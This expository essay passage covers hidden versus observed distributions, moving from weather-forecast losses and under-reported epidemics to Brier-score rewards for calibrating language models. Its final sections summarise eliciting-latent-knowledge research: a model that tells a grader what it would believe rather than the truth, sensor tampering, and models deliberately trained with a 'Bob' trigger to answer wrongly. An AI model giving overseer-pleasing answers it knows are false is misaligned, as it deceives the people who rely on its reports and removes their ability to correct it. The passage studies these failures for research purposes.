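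Changing the loss can help. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared twelve losses and found that the CRPS and the energy score computed over the whole globe both left small-scale variation poorly constrained. They got more realistic maps by splitting each map into broad patterns and progressively finer details, and scoring each part separately. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of score. ECMWF's operational AI ensemble now uses a loss of this type.

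All these failures concern outcomes that instruments record, so they are examples of the gap between what a loss rewards and the full observed distribution. Better metrics can expose them using the same data. FGN's hidden variable is a set of 32 random numbers that do not represent anything in the atmosphere. As in factor analysis, a rotated set would work equally well.

### How many people were infected?

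In epidemics, the harder problem is inferring the hidden distribution from the observed one. If a town of 20,000 people reports 1,000 cases, there may have been 2,000 infections with half reported, or 10,000 with a tenth reported. With 2,000 infections, 90 percent of the town has escaped infection, and if ten people died, the disease killed 0.5 percent of those infected. With 10,000 infections, those figures fall to 50 percent and 0.1 percent.

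The shape of an epidemic over time is not necessarily enough to identify the hidden variables. The standard SIR model divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* examines a version with three unknowns: the infection rate, the share of infections reported and the share of people immune at the start. Two features of the reported curve, its early growth rate and its final total, carry information about these unknowns, but many combinations of the three match both.

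Suppose the early growth rate implies that each infected person infects 1.5 others at first. The model then predicts that 58 percent of susceptible people will eventually catch the disease. Reported cases, as a share of the population, equal

(share reported) × (share susceptible at the start) × 0.58

so the final total determines only the product of the first two shares. If 5.8 percent of the population appears in the reports, each row of this table fits:

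| Immune at the start | Infections reported | Population infected | Population immune afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 58% | 58% |
| 50% | 20% | 29% | 79% |
| 90% | 100% | 6% | 96% |

If the three epidemics start with matching numbers of infections, their reported curves are identical throughout, so more complete records of the same curve would not help tell them apart.

*Integrative modelling of reported case numbers and seroprevalence reveals time-dependent test efficiency* fitted a model of the first COVID-19 wave in Munich to reported infections, hospital patients, deaths and dates of first symptoms from March to early June 2020. The model reproduced the case numbers correctly, but many of its parameters remained poorly determined.

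Estimates of transmission can also depend on the modeler's assumptions. *Estimating Dengue Transmission Intensity from Case-Notification Data from Multiple Countries* tried different assumptions about immunity. A person can catch dengue up to four times, and case reports don't show whether third and fourth infections spread the disease. Estimates of how many people one case would infect in a population without immunity were up to twice as high under the assumption that only first and second infections spread it. The estimate of how much later infections contribute to reported disease reproduced the flat prior, so the case data added no information about that contribution.

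Estimates of infections from different epidemic models can also differ by more than their stated uncertainties imply. *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence* compared two models of US states and found that their estimates of active infections typically differed by 63 percent. The models' stated uncertainties were 45 and 23 percent. Independent errors of those sizes would produce differences of about 50 percent, so the stated uncertainties were somewhat too small.

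### What antibody surveys added

Testing a random sample of residents for antibodies measures past infection without relying on reports. In the town of 20,000, 10 percent of residents would test positive under one explanation and 50 percent under the other. With a sample of 500 people, the standard error is about 1 to 2 percentage points, so one survey would distinguish the two explanations.

Belgium's first wave resembled the second explanation. According to *Wording the trajectory of the three-year COVID-19 epidemic in a general population*, health authorities recorded 61,000 cases, while antibody surveys implied 540,000 infections, so about 11 percent of infections were reported. The second wave had 504,000 reported cases, and surveys afterward implied 1.6 million infections. The reported share was therefore nearly a third, or closer to a half if the 1.6 million includes the first wave.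 Reported cases rose about eightfold between the waves, while infections rose at most threefold. A model that assumed a constant reporting share would have attributed the whole increase in reported cases to an increase in infections.

A model that includes the share of infections reported can match case counts while inferring many more infections than were observed. In *COVID-19 Surveillance in Madagascar and Urban Burkina Faso*, an SIR model followed the observed peaks in both countries. It estimated 4,641 infections behind 503 observed cases in Madagascar, and a higher ratio of infections to cases in Burkina Faso. The researchers compared the model's predictions with antibody tests on stored blood samples from Madagascar. The samples came from patients with fever, so they may not represent the population as well as a random survey would.

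In Munich, reported cases alone were not enough to determine how the share of infections detected by tests had changed over time, or how contacts that could spread the virus had changed. Modelers could estimate both by combining the case counts with a citywide antibody survey. Such a survey counts everyone infected up to a certain date, so the estimated timing of these changes still depends partly on the model.

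Antibody tests can also be wrong. *The impact of stratified immunity on the transmission dynamics of influenza* compared infections with the rise in the number of people above a standard antibody threshold, and found that the threshold missed nearly 20 percent of infections. Some people's antibodies never reached it, and others were already above it when they caught the virus. At that error rate, a survey of the town would find about 1,600 infections if there had been 2,000. This would bias an estimate of the reporting share but would not make 2,000 infections look like 10,000.

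Antibody surveys also leave some questions about an epidemic open, because they show who has been infected but not by whom. The dengue researchers had earlier found a similar dependence on the immunity assumption when they used antibody data.

### What a language model's probabilities are about

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and its initial training minimizes the log score on real text. At the optimum, its probabilities match how texts continue. The truth of a statement is a hidden variable because it influences what people write, but the training text does not record it separately. Suppose 80 percent of articles about the bridge attribute its closures to repairs, although ships cause two thirds of them. The model then gets the best possible score by giving "repairs" a probability of 0.8.

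*Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a LessWrong forum post, gives an extreme example. A model may write in fluent Danish that it does not speak Danish, because that is the most likely continuation. The log score trains the model to match the whole distribution of text rather than only predict the most likely continuation, but matching that distribution does not make the text true.

A language model with calibrated word predictions can still give calibrated answers if the text it learned from is mostly accurate, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not find this in models that reason step by step before answering. Developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to get more reward. They typically give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

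Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected score is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. If p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while stating certainty scores 0.20.

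Some proper scores fail in this role. With the log score in place of the Brier score, an answer that has a 0.6 chance of being correct, given with a confidence of 0.6, earns −0.07 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with bounded proper scores, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough.

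The test of the method used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the paragraphs were missing, so the model could not always know the answer. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its share of correct answers, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other data sets | Calibration error |
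|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the second row was right 63 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had given every answer 100 percent confidence. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all of this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. Despite the low calibration error, the model's confidence still did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score with the term was 0.21, only slightly better than the score of about 0.24 that a constant confidence of 62 percent would have earned on the same questions.

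Later work has varied the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to different statements of confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some other recent rewards are not proper scores, so they do not necessarily encourage calibration.

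### From resolved questions to unresolved ones

The same scores apply to models that forecast events. A long enough record of resolved questions shows whether a model's forecasts are calibrated for questions of that kind.

Extending the result to other questions means assuming they are similar. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 when the questions changed, even though all had known answers. A forecaster with a good record on elections and share prices over three months may be poorly calibrated about technology over twenty years.

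Even on a single list of questions, a forecaster's record can be misleading if some questions resolve sooner than others. Suppose 100 questions are asked in January about whether various events will happen by the end of the year. Each event has a 30 percent chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 15 questions have resolved "yes", but none can resolve "no" until the end of December. Because all the resolved questions are "yes", a forecaster who correctly said 30 percent every time appears to have given probabilities that were far too low, and one who said 90 percent looks much better.

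No such record will exist for questions that never resolve, such as what caused an event that left no evidence. The Brier reward can't score answers to these questions either. Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer key, so the model learned to predict whether its answers would match the key. Where the key is wrong, a model earns the highest reward by predicting the key's wrong answer.

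### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more troubling version of this problem. Suppose a model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and people use it to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, since this helps it predict the images, and the people using it would want that information.

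An obvious approach is to ask the model questions and reward answers that people judge to be correct. Imagine that the model watches the bridge through a camera and several other sensors, while the person who grades its answers sees only the camera. Two different ways of answering "Is the bridge open?" fit the training equally well:

| Bridge | Camera | Answer from the model's own best estimate | Answer the grader would believe |
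|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Working | Open | Open |
| Shut | Working | Shut | Shut |
| Shut | Frozen on an old image | Shut | Open |

If training includes only a working camera, honest and dishonest answers both get full marks. If it includes frozen cameras, the grader marks the honest answer wrong, so training favors the dishonest one. More judgments from the same grader don't help in either case. Those judgments are the observed outcome and the model's estimate is the hidden variable, so this is the same gap between observed and hidden distributions.

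*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the argument as theorems. In the paper, an answer is honest if the model assigns it the highest probability, and an agent is capable if it earns the highest possible reward under every change of conditions in a given set. If the grader makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every capable agent simulates the grader. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the grader, unless the method favors honest agents over others that perform equally well.

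The second theorem shows that training may fail, but not that it will or how often. It covers methods that select agents only by their behavior in training. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others that perform equally well, and whether this favors honesty is an empirical question. The theorems also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If nothing in a model's internal description corresponds to "open", it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

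One reply is to give the grader better instruments. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A second camera on the bridge would similarly let the grader mark the third row correctly. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

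Another reply is to look inside the model, which provides a kind of data that its answers do not. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests this on models deliberately trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal values as input. The probes, especially those in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong.

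This is evidence that a model can retain the right answer internally while giving another, and that people can sometimes extract it. The test was easier than the bridge problem in that the researchers knew the correct answers and could check the probes against them. The most successful probe also needed labeled examples. If those labels come from someone who sees only the camera feed, a probe could learn to detect what that person would believe, and its answers would look right until the camera froze.
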